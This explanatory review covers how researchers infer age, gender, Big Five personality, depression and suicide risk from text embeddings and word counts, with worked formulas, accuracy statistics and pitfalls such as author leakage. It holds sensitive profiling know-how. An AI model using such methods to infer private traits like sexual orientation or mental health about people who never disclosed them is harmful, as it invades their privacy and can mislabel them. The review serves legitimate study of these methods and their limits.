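# Inferring Age, Gender, Personality and Suicide Risk from Text Embeddings: Methods, Accuracy and Privacy Harms

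## What is inferred about writers, and how success is measured

People write differently according to their age, gender, personality and state of mind. The differences are slight in any one sentence but add up over hundreds of posts, so a statistical model can use them to estimate traits that the writer never stated. Many researchers now build such models on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text. Psychologists hope to use these models as a cheap supplement to questionnaires and clinical screening. Benton (2018), in *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, writes that platform developers also use numerical summaries of people to build recommendation systems, marketers to target advertisements, and researchers to gauge public opinion group by group.

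Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021) ran a typical version of the procedure in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*. They took Facebook posts from volunteers who had each written at least 1,000 words, ran the posts through a language model called RoBERTa, and averaged the output into 768 numbers per person. They compressed these numbers and trained a small linear model on 500 people whose traits they knew. For people outside the training sample, estimated age correlated with stated age at 0.73, gender estimates had an F1 score of 0.82, and extraversion estimates had an adjusted correlation of 0.35. The same method sorted Reddit users who had posted in a forum about suicidal thoughts into four levels of suicide risk, with an F1 of 0.42.

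No single person in that work received all four estimates. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, came closer by estimating age, gender and depression for the same 120 American adults, who shared their Facebook posts and phone text messages and filled in a survey. The study used models that count words and topics, which other researchers had trained on other people's Facebook posts. Estimates from the Facebook posts correlated at 0.68 with age and 0.36 with depression scores, and gender was correct for 91% of people. With text messages, the correlations fell to 0.45 for age and 0.29 for depression, and gender was correct for 80%. A version built on RoBERTa embeddings did worse on depression, with correlations of 0.25 from Facebook and 0.08 from text messages, though with 120 people a measured correlation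 of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.41.

### Text embeddings and word counts

The language model that produces the embeddings is the encoder. BERT and RoBERTa are the usual ones in this literature. Both belong to the transformer family, and both learned by filling in missing words across very large amounts of text, so that texts with similar meaning or style end up with similar numbers. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per text:

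| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Best party ever last night | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Great evening out with everyone | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Quarterly report finally finished | (0.1, 0.7, 0.6) |

The first two texts are 0.17 apart, and the first and third are 1.08 apart. If one person wrote all three, the average of their embeddings, (0.6, 0.33, 0.3), is that person's user embedding. A second small model, the predictor, estimates a trait from the user embedding.

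A plain word count would put the same three texts as far apart as possible, because they share no words. A hand-made list with "party" and "evening" under a social heading would bring the first two together, but only because somebody had thought of both words. Context matters too. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, found that people high in neuroticism wrote "sick of", and not just "sick". A transformer computes the numbers for a word from the words around it, so the two uses of "sick" get different numbers without anyone listing the phrase. The drawback is that the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning that a person could name, whereas anyone can read a word count.

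### Where the labels come from

To train a predictor, researchers need people for whom they already have a record of the trait. This record is the label, and the predictor learns to reproduce it whether or not it accurately reflects the trait.

Success is simplest to define for age and gender. The Facebook volunteers stated both, so a good prediction means the model can estimate what a person would put on a form. Those answers depend on the form's options, and the gender field in Ganesan and colleagues' data offered only male and female.

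The label for extraversion is a score on a questionnaire, not a plain fact such as age. The questionnaire measures the Big Five, the standard personality model, which rates people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Volunteers in the Facebook data answered between 20 and 100 items. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reports a correlation of only 0.50 between the same people's openness scores on two occasions. A model of extraversion therefore predicts the result of one questionnaire, and noise in that result limits how accurate any model can be.

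Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, had readers rate people's suicide risk as none, low, moderate or severe from their posts in the Reddit forum SuicideWatch. Four clinicians agreed with each other well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while paid crowd workers reached 0.55. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, then used the crowd workers' ratings as both training and test labels for the competition data that Ganesan and colleagues later used. The researchers had no information on suicide attempts or deaths. An accurate model on these data therefore reproduces what a lay reader would think of the posts, which is an easier task because the reader formed that opinion from the same text the model receives. These labels can't be used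 to test whether the writer was in fact in danger.

In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) used diagnosis codes from medical records as their label. They recruited 683 emergency department patients, 114 of whom had a code for depression, and gave the model only posts written before the first such code. This design is much stronger than taking the label from the text, since a clinician made the judgement and made it later. But doctors often miss depression, and depressed patients without a diagnosis count as healthy in these data, so the claim is only about who will get a diagnosis in one hospital system.

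### Measures of accuracy

For traits that vary along a scale, most studies report the correlation, r. Suppose a model estimates the ages of five people aged 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 as 24, 23, 29, 28 and 31. For each person, the true age minus the average true age is multiplied by the estimate minus the average estimate. These products add up to 95. The largest sum possible for two lists with this much spread is about 107, and r is the ratio of the two sums, 0.89. Correlation measures only how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true ages, so r is high even though the model estimates the 40-year-old's age as 31. It would still be 0.89 if every estimate were ten years lower.

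Personality studies often report a disattenuated correlation, which corrects r upward for unreliable measurement. Ganesan and colleagues assumed reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.77, and the correction divides r by the square root of their product, about 0.73. Their corrected correlation of 0.35 for extraversion therefore corresponds to a raw r of about 0.25. The corrected figure is appropriate for studying how closely language and extraversion are related apart from measurement error, but the raw figure applies when scoring individuals.

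Traits with separate classes need other measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model, given one random person from each of two classes, ranks the two correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.93 for gender means that the model ranks 93% of such pairs correctly, but people often misread it as the share of individuals the model classifies correctly.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that are flagged. It stays low if either one is low. For example, Shing and colleagues compared crowd workers' ratings of 245 Reddit users with the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians placed 44 users at severe risk. The crowd workers placed 96 there, including 34 of the clinicians' 44. Precision is 34/96, or 35%, recall is 34/44, or 77%, and F1 is 0.49. The same calculation gives 0.70 for no risk,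 0.34 for low and 0.49 for moderate. Macro-F1, the plain average of the four, is 0.50.

The model scored 0.42 for suicide risk, while one that always answered "severe" would score about 0.15 on the same test users, so the embeddings clearly carry a signal. However, the 0.42 measures agreement with crowd workers, who score only 0.50 at matching clinicians.

F1 and precision both depend on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Suppose a depression test catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a sample of 300 depressed and 300 healthy people, it flags 240 and 30, so its precision is 89%. With 100 depressed and 500 healthy people, the same test flags 80 and 50, and precision drops to 62%. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are depressed,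 it flags 80 true cases and 990 false ones, and precision is about 7%. Eichstaedt and colleagues matched each depressed patient with five others to imitate the real frequency of depression, whereas earlier studies had used samples closer to half and half. Suicide risk is rarer than depression, so false alarms become the main difficulty in predicting it.

### What a correlation means for one person

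Correlations are hard to feel, and there is a way to turn them into a plain probability. Suppose the estimate and the true score both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Then the chance that the estimate puts a person on the correct side of the median is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π.

East Carolina University's *CL*, a statistics teaching note, credits the formula to a 1994 article by Dunlap. If the true score is written as r times the estimate plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise, and each person is plotted by estimate and noise, the points form a round cloud, so a person is equally likely to lie in any direction from its centre. One line through the centre divides high estimates from low, another divides high true scores from low, and the angle between them is arccos(r). The estimate misplaces the people in the two wedges of that angle between the lines, which take up arccos(r)/π of the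 circle. Everyone else is placed correctly, so the formula is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

At r = 0.3 the chance is 60%, and at r = 0.7 it is 75%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The raw extraversion correlation of 0.25 corresponds to 58%, and the age correlation of 0.73 to 76%. The formula fits age less well because the Facebook volunteers were mostly young, with a mean age of 23 and a long tail of older people.

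Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, splits people into thirds instead. At r = 0.25, the language-based estimate puts a person in the correct third 40.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Of those it places in the top third, 44% belong there and 24% belong in the bottom third. People's own answers correlate at about 0.50 with those of someone who knows them well, and at that level 49% of people are placed in the correct third. Two different questionnaires for the same trait correlate at about 0.70 and agree on the third only 58% of the time. The language-based estimate is therefore well short of a friend's opinion, which itself picks the wrong third about half the time.

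Mõttus also points out that a correlation too weak to be very informative for one person can still matter across very large groups. Being right 58% of the time can be enough for a public-health team comparing regions or for an advertiser, but it is a bigger problem for a person affected by a single decision. Ganesan and colleagues state that they do not intend their models for mental health care or for publicly labelling individuals.

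### From word lists to transformers

The oldest method counts words from predefined lists. The standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), had 64 categories in its 2007 version, from articles and prepositions to family and the body, and it reports the share of a person's words in each. Pennebaker and King applied it in 1999 to diaries and college assignments, among other texts, and found that neurotic writers used more negative-emotion words. Samples stayed small for years. In 2010, Yarkoni studied single words in the blogs of 406 people and found only 13 that correlated reliably with conscientiousness. Kosinski and colleagues then showed that prediction did not need text. They recorded which Facebook pages 58,466 American volunteers had "liked", compressed the record to 100 numbers per person, and fitted simple regressions. Predicted and actual values correlated at r = 0.75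 for age, 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, and the AUC was 0.93 for gender and 0.88 for sexual orientation among men. Fewer than 5% of the users whom they labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so avoiding such pages would have protected very few of them.

Schwartz and colleagues studied writing at the same scale, with about 75,000 volunteers from the same Facebook application, myPersonality. (Ganesan and colleagues also used its data, so much of the evidence in this field rests on one pool of young, English-speaking Facebook users from 2009 to 2011.) They took words, phrases and topics from the posts themselves instead of using fixed word lists. Compared with LIWC on the same people, this open-vocabulary method raised accuracy for gender from 78.4% to 91.9%, the correlation for age from 0.65 to 0.84, and that for extraversion from 0.27 to 0.38. Researchers were slow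 to adopt transformers because data sets in this field often hold only a few hundred people, while the encoders have hundreds of millions of parameters to adjust. Most teams in the 2019 suicide-risk competition did not use them. The solution was to leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small predictor on its output. The gain over word lists can be slight. *Head versus heart*, a comparison of methods on Facebook posts, reports correlations with depression scores of 0.28 for LIWC, 0.31 for BERT, and 0.25 for age and gender alone, with no text.

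## How a text embedding becomes a prediction about its author

In 2021, Ganesan and colleagues described the full procedure for predicting a trait with a frozen (unchanged) encoder, and psychologists still follow it with minor changes.

### From tokens to one list per person

An encoder first splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base version of RoBERTa. Each layer adds a weighted mixture of the other tokens' lists to each token's list, so "sick" gets different numbers when "of" follows it. Each layer produces 768 numbers per token. Ganesan and colleagues used the numbers from the second-to-last layer because earlier research had found that this layer consistently captures both meaning and grammar.

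They averaged the token lists to get one list per message, then averaged the messages to get the user embedding:

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

u = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_M) / M

Here h₁ to h_T are the lists for the T tokens of one message, and m₁ to m_M are the results for the person's M messages.

Take the invented writer of the three messages about parties and a quarterly report, and call this person Sam. With three numbers instead of 768, the tokens of Sam's first message might leave the encoder like this:

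| Token | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Best | (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) |
| party | (1.0, 0.0, 0.1) |
| ever | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) |
| last | (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) |
| night | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) |

Their average is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the embedding given earlier for that message. Averaging it with the embeddings of the other two messages gives Sam's user embedding, (0.6, 0.33, 0.3).

Averaging message embeddings loses information. A one-word reply counts as much as a long post, and a writer who swings between elation and despair can have the same average as someone whose mood is always middling. One alternative is to join a person's messages and encode them together. Marker, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment* and found no consistent gain from joining. For 1,307 people with about six short texts each,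 joining lowered the average correlation across outcomes from 0.57 to 0.55. For 120 people with about 85 texts each, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.48.

### Shortening the list and fitting the predictor

Many of the 768 numbers rise and fall together, so a shorter list can carry most of what distinguishes one user from another. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which users differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. Keeping the first k directions leaves k numbers per person. PCA needs no labels, so Ganesan and colleagues could run it on about 56,000 Facebook users without using their traits. If μ is the average embedding of those users and W holds the k directions, then

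z = (u − μ) W.

Subtracting μ removes the large part that all users' vectors have in common after averaging over many messages. Suppose μ is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and PCA keeps two directions, (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If Sam's vector minus μ is (0.1, −0.07, 0.1), Sam's coordinates along these directions are 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.07 ≈ 0.12 and 0.10.

The predictor is a weighted sum of these numbers:

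ŷ = b + θ₁z₁ + … + θ_k z_k

If training for age produced b = 23 and weights of −30 and 20, Sam's estimated age is 23 − 3.6 + 2 = 21.4. For gender, logistic regression calculates a sum s in the same way and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). With b = 0 and weights of 4 and −1, s is 0.38 and the estimated probability that Sam is a woman is 0.59.

For a trait on a scale, training picks the weights that make this quantity smallest:

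Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ (θ₁² + … + θ_k²)

The first part adds up the squared errors over the labelled people. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is ridge regression. Ganesan and colleagues repeated the training on ten random samples of labelled users and averaged the results. For the Facebook tasks, they tested on 5,000 people they had kept out of both the PCA and the training.

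### Why a few hundred people are too few for 768 inputs

If a researcher has two labelled people and three inputs per person, some set of weights will almost always reproduce both ages exactly. Another set would fit just as well if the researcher had swapped the ages. The same is true with 500 people and 768 inputs. Without a penalty, a perfect fit to the training data is practically guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the weights will work for anyone else.

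Having somewhat more people than inputs doesn't solve this problem. For ordinary regression with no penalty, n people and p normally distributed inputs, the squared error on new people exceeds the unavoidable error by a proportion of about p / (n − p − 1). With 500 people, the excess is about 15% for 64 inputs and 400% for 400 inputs.

PCA and the ridge penalty both deal with this by reducing the weight on minor directions. Ridge regression multiplies the weight along each PCA direction by d / (d + λ), where d is the sum of the labelled users' squared values along that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with d = 90 keeps 90% of its weight and one with d = 1 keeps 9%. PCA sets the weights for the minor directions to zero. It should therefore add little to a ridge penalty, and Ganesan and colleagues mostly found this. With 500 users, cutting RoBERTa's 768 numbers to 128 changed the score by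 0.015 or less on six of seven tasks and lowered it by 0.03 on suicide risk. PCA helped most when the signal was weak and there were few users. With 100 users, it raised the adjusted correlation for openness from 0.21 to 0.25 but did not help with age.

They also worked out how many dimensions are enough. For each sample size they tried 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and all 768, and noted the smallest number whose score fell within the 95% confidence range of the best one:

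| Kind of trait | 50 labelled users | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000–2,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender (three tasks) | 16 | 128 | 512 | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| Personality (two tasks) | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 | 181 |
| Mental health (two tasks) | 16 | 22 | 45 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Values such as 22 and 90 are medians across tasks, taken on a logarithmic scale. Information about age and gender is spread across the whole embedding, so with 500 people it is best to keep every dimension. For personality and mental health, a twelfth of the dimensions is enough at that size. The low values for the smallest samples are less reliable, because with 50 people the scores vary so much between samples that almost any setting falls within the range of the best one, and 16 was the smallest number tested. The suicide-risk data contained only 496 training users, so beyond that size the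 extra people in the mental-health row can come only from the other task, which predicts teachers' ratings of 11-year-olds from their school essays.

Other ways of shortening the list did no better than PCA overall. A small neural network (an autoencoder) matched PCA when it learned from 56,000 unlabelled users. With only 500 users, the autoencoder did worse than PCA, whose correlation for age fell only from 0.729 to 0.726. Researchers without a large pool of extra text can therefore still use PCA.

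More recent work often drops the compression and tunes the penalty. Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, joined the embeddings of four answers end to end, giving 4,096 numbers per person, and trained on 600 people. They chose λ from a range of one millionth to one million by testing each value on people left out of the fit. The model worked well on new participants. Skipping the tuning can make predictions worse. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, fixed the penalty at 1 with 1,536 inputs, and the average correlation fell from 0.31 with 82 training people to 0.27 with 414. They say the untuned penalty is likely part of the reason.

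The penalty also pulls every estimate towards the average. As a result, Wiebel and colleagues' model overestimated the needs of people who were well and underestimated those of people in serious trouble. In screening, the underestimates are the dangerous error. The researchers largely corrected the bias by stretching the predictions to match the spread of human ratings, which did not lower the correlation.

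### Frozen encoders against fine-tuned ones

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's own parameters during training on the labelled data. Ganesan and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two of RoBERTa's twelve layers, which still meant adjusting millions of parameters using at most 10,000 messages. They gave both methods no more than 20 messages per user and averaged the results over five trials.

| Labelled users | Age (r), frozen | Age (r), fine-tuned | Gender (F1), frozen | Gender (F1), fine-tuned |
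|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Fine-tuning performed slightly worse than the frozen method on age and much worse on gender, even after an extensive search over training settings. The two methods also handle messages differently. Fine-tuning trained on each message separately, labeled with its writer's age or gender, and combined the predictions at the end, so a message like "happy birthday!" became a training example for a particular age. The frozen method averages a person's messages first and predicts once. Some of fine-tuning's deficit probably comes from training on messages that contain almost no information about the writer. However, fine-tuning had smaller errors for people who wrote informally, with swearing and internet slang. With all of a person's messages instead of 20, the frozen method reached 0.73 for age and 0.82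 for gender. That gain is larger than the gap between the two methods for age, but smaller for gender.

The choice of encoder also made a modest difference. With 500 users, RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet were within 0.014 of each other on age, and GPT-2 was about 0.05 behind. RoBERTa did best on most tasks, but BERT was better on suicide risk. GPT-2 learned to predict each word from the words before it, so its embedding of a token contains no information about later words, which may be why it did worse.

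### Topic, style, grammar and self-reference

An encoder learns about authors as a by-product of learning to fill in missing words, because who is writing affects which words are likely. In "my ___ won't let me go out tonight", the missing word is probably "mum" if the writer is fifteen and "wife" or "boss" if the writer is forty. An encoder that picks up cues to age from the rest of the text will guess better, so training favours embeddings that reflect those cues. Results from small samples support this explanation. With 100 labelled users, a linear predictor on top of a frozen RoBERTa reaches a correlation of 0.65 for age. So few examples could not teach a linear model what a teenager sounds like, so the embeddings must already contain that information in an easily usable form.

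*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) offers indirect evidence that personality can be predicted from embeddings. Its researchers used contrasting behaviour to build a separate representation of each trait inside a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The relations between the traits matched those in millions of human ratings, and the researchers conclude that the structure is latent in language itself. But this result concerns how people describe one another, and a model could reproduce it without being able to tell an extravert's posts from an introvert's.

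The most obvious signals are a text's topic and what its author states outright. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, embedded over a million Reddit comments with a small encoder and trained simple classifiers on them. Traits were easiest to predict in forums about personal finance, where people write things like "I'm a single male" and describe their careers. Predictions were poor in a forum for one particular personality type, perhaps because its members discuss personality in general terms. Introversion was hard to detect among teenagers trading short jokes but easier in a forum about Donald Trump, where comments were longer. These comparisons only included pairs of forum and trait that an earlier search had found promising, so traits are probably harder to predict in a typical forum.

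Grammar also carries some signal. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), articles such as "the" made up 8.5% of men's words and 8.0% of women's, while words about social life made up 7.5% of men's and 8.3% of women's. Nobody would notice a difference of half a percentage point in a single post, but a predictor can combine many such differences. The difference in article use remained after chat models rephrased the texts.

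The way people use a word can signal the opposite of its plain meaning. Marker and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of people with high and low depression scores and checked where individual words fell along it. "Alright" fell on the healthy side in a standard RoBERTa model but on the depressed side in a version trained further on whole sentences, presumably because people who write that they are alright often aren't.

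In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues compared the main PCA directions of embeddings with hand-made word categories. In the analysis for neuroticism, one direction correlated at 0.63 with words about politics. Because this correlation is between two descriptions of the text, it shows only that the embeddings contain the topic, not that neurotic people write about politics. Adding selected word-category features to the embeddings did not improve accuracy, so the embeddings probably already held whatever was useful in those features.

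### Three routes to the same estimate

Anyone who wants to estimate a trait from text can train a predictor on frozen embeddings, fine-tune a language model, or ask a chat model.

| | Predictor on frozen embeddings | Fine-tuned model | Zero-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Some hundreds of people | Hundreds at least, and more for smaller models | None |
| Cost | Low: one pass over the text, then seconds of training | Higher: training on a graphics processor or a paid service, plus trial and error | No training, but a fee or computing time for every text |
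| What a person can inspect | A few weights on numbers without names | Very little | A written explanation, which may not be how the model reached its score |

The first route is cheap enough for a student project. Maharjan and colleagues embedded about 935,000 Reddit posts with RoBERTa in roughly two hours for free. OpenAI's small embedding model took 48 hours and cost about $20. The encoder that Wiebel and colleagues used has 335 million parameters and runs on ordinary hardware, so a clinic could process patients' answers without sending them to anyone. It also always gives the same result for the same text, whereas a company can change a commercial chat model at any time.

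Zhu and colleagues tested all three routes on the same 518 adults, using interview transcripts of about 3,000 words each and scores from a ten-item personality questionnaire. Prompting GPT-5 mini worked poorly, with a best correlation of 0.16, for conscientiousness. For the same trait, ridge regression on embeddings from OpenAI's large embedding model reached 0.57, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72. The test set had only about 104 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.69 for ridge regression and from 0.61 to 0.80 for the fine-tuned model.

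The two higher figures also warrant caution because the interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, students and others. Each study asked its own questions, so a model can identify the study from the transcript. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a trained model would show some correlation just by identifying the study, but a prompted model would not.

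Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa and the open model LLaMA-2, with a method that adjusts a small number of added parameters, but neither scored above 0.35 on any trait. Fine-tuning gave an advantage only with a much larger commercial model, which learned from whole transcripts rather than single messages. Its result therefore conflicts less than it may seem to with the 2021 finding that fine-tuning performs worse.

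Prompting has worked better elsewhere. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial chat models score personality from people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as those from purpose-built machine-learning models, or better, and averaging the scores of several chat models worked best. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that prompting was the weakest method and fine-tuning the strongest, though every method had some validity. They also found that writing tasks designed to bring out a trait worked better than generic ones. This may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since a diary of someone's thoughts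 probably reveals more about personality than an account of a fire.

Chat models also tend to make moderate predictions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users would. Their answers often stayed near the middle of the scale for users at the extremes, and giving the models more of a user's text did not reliably help.

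Results for depression are similar. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* reports that, on patients' written accounts of themselves, prompting reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 and a classifier on embeddings reached 0.84. In *DepressLLM* (2025), the two approaches performed comparably. According to *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025), prompting does well at deciding whether someone is depressed but worse at judging how severely. On the current evidence, a few hundred labels are worth having whenever the estimate has to be on a scale. Nearly everyone lacks those labels and can only use prompting.

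### Newer and larger embedding models

The basic method has changed little, mostly in the choice of encoder. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* describes averaging the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa-large over tokens and fitting a regression to the result. Wiebel and colleagues do the same with a newer encoder.

Many recent encoders are document-tuned. After the fill-in-the-blank stage, their developers train them on pairs of related texts so that both texts in a pair get similar embeddings. Marker and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with a version tuned in this way on about a billion pairs. Averaged over outcomes such as depression, drinking and personality, the tuned version raised the correlation by 0.055 among the 120 people with many texts and by 0.012 among the 1,307 people with few. These gains are real but small, and the larger one rests on only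 120 people. The tuned version's best layers were also later. In the smaller group, its best layer was 19 of 24, compared with layer 10 for the untuned model. The second-to-last layer is therefore a reasonable default but not the best choice for every encoder.

Size seems to matter more, at least for some traits. Zhu and colleagues put four encoders through the same ridge regression:

| Encoder | Numbers per text | Conscientiousness (r) | Agreeableness (r) | Extraversion (r) |
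|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 768 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| E5-large-v2 | 1,024 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises with model size for the first two traits but not for extraversion, where the smallest encoder was the most accurate. The models also differ in training data and method, so size may not be the cause. In Maharjan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's small model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.83 for every trait, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for the free RoBERTa and 0.73 to 0.75 for BERT.

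Newer encoders also make it practical to add context. Wiebel and colleagues found that placing the question in front of each answer before encoding improved accuracy significantly. An answer like "no, never" is hard to interpret without knowing that the question was about suicidal thoughts. Models that use better encoders still need labeled data, but only a limited amount. Wiebel and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on 500 people achieved correlations within 0.05 of those trained on 963.

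### Author leakage

All these scores are meaningful only if nobody in the test set is also in the training set. If 100 writers with 50 posts each were labelled by coin toss, the labels would have nothing to do with the writing, so no method could predict them for a new writer. But if a random 80% of the posts went into the training set and the rest into the test set, practically every writer would appear in both. A model could then learn to recognise each writer's habits and the label that goes with them, and score close to 100%. Assigning each writer's posts entirely to one set would lower the score to about 50%, the correct result for random labels.

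Author leakage occurs when posts by the same person appear in both the training and test data, so a model can score well by recognizing the author instead of inferring the trait. Embeddings make this easy because the same features that hint at a person's age or mood also help to identify the person. Splitting the data by author prevents it by keeping each person's posts in only one set. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research in which splitting by post inflated results by 5 to 10 percentage points. That figure comes from authorship tasks, so the inflation for mental health prediction could be larger or smaller.

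Ganesan and colleagues largely avoid the problem of a model recognizing people it saw in training, because they represent each person as a single row of numbers and always test on different people. This problem is more likely in studies that predict from single posts. Maharjan and colleagues treated each of their 935,102 posts as an independent sample and split them 80:10:10. The posts came from at most 1,568 people, or about 600 each, so if the split was random, nearly everyone in the test set would also be in the training set. Their AUC of 0.82 could then come from recognizing those writers as much as from inferring personality. The prompted chat model they compared with their own model had no such advantage.

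*Personality Latents* (2026) uses the same Reddit collection, PANDORA, and shows how easily the problem can arise. The public copy its researchers used was missing all author names, so they identified each person by their unique combination of five trait scores and kept each person's posts in one set. A random split of that copy would have caused leakage without an obvious warning.

A related error occurs when researchers cut posts into segments and duplicate examples from rare classes before splitting the data, because pieces or copies of one post can then end up in both the training and test sets. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), Hammad and Rababah report that macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when they split by original post and duplicated only the training examples.

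Some researchers split their data by time as well as by author. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) keeps every user on one side of each split, and also trains on 3,343 users who first appeared before 2022 and tests on 2,994 who appeared later. The test across time is closer to real use, where a model is applied to new people, and slang and topics have changed since it was trained.

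## Age, gender and other demographic traits: how accurate the inference is

The reported accuracy of inferring age and gender from text ranges from near-perfect to no better than guessing, depending on how much a person wrote, where they wrote it and how typical they are of their group.

### Embeddings and word counts on Facebook

With 500 labelled Facebook users, Ganesan and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.73 for age and an F1 of 0.82 for gender. Their F1 for gender was higher, at 0.86, on short essays by British schoolchildren. The essays averaged fewer than 200 words, while every Facebook user had written at least 1,000, so more text per person does not always mean a better estimate. The children were all 11 and came from a national sample born in a single week of 1958, so the predictor could not have used age differences to tell boys from girls. Boys and girls in 1969 grew up with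 rather different expectations, which may have made gender easier to predict.

An older method scores even higher on adults. The ready-made word list that Liu and colleagues used to infer age and gender came from the posts of tens of thousands of Facebook users. Its estimates correlate with Facebook users' ages at 0.86 and are right about gender for 90% of them.

The word list had roughly a hundred times as much training data, so this comparison doesn't show that word counts beat transformers. An encoder is already trained on general text, so labels from 500 people are enough to reach most of its accuracy. A word list needs many people because it has a separate weight for each word, even when words such as "homework" and "exam" both suggest a young writer. With many people, though, the list has thousands of weights to adjust, while the predictor on RoBERTa has only 768. In Ganesan and colleagues'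 tests, the embedding scores levelled off as the number of labelled users grew into the thousands. The encoder therefore seems to help when labels are scarce and to add much less when they are plentiful, though this is partly a guess because the two scores come from different test samples.

Liu and colleagues' study of 120 volunteers shows more clearly how training data affects accuracy. The researchers trained models from scratch on the volunteers' Facebook posts, always testing on a person left out of the training. These models reached a correlation of 0.61 for age and 75% accuracy for gender, compared with 0.68 and 91% for the ready-made list. About 69% of the volunteers were women, so always guessing "woman" would have been almost as accurate as the researchers' gender model. Training on Facebook posts and testing on text messages lowered gender accuracy to 63%, which is worse than always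 guessing "woman".

A correlation between predicted and actual age can be converted into an error in years. If ages in a population have a standard deviation of 10 years, the typical error (root mean square) of the best linear estimate is 10 × √(1 − r²) years. That is 6.8 years at r = 0.73 and 5.1 years at r = 0.86, compared with 10 years when guessing the average age for everyone.

### Writing outside Facebook

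Accuracy can be much lower on other kinds of text. *Too good to be true?* (2020) tested predictors on ordinary and abusive writing collected from participants. The best age predictor was off by an average of 9.1 years on the ordinary writing and 10.0 years on the abusive writing. Gender accuracy was 64% on the ordinary writing and 70% on the abusive writing, in a sample that was 64% male.

There is also less evidence on older people than the headline figures suggest. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017), a review, found that most studies capped predicted ages somewhere between 30 and 40. In one comparison it describes, only a quarter of age estimates fell within three years of the age on the user's profile, and three quarters fell within 11 years.

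In their 2026 Reddit study, Agarwalla and Sayer attempted the harder task of inferring a trait from a single comment. They report lift, the gain in macro-F1 over always guessing the most common group. Averaged over forums, lift was 0.25 for both gender and living in the United States and 0.24 for being under 25, slightly higher than for the personality types they also tested.

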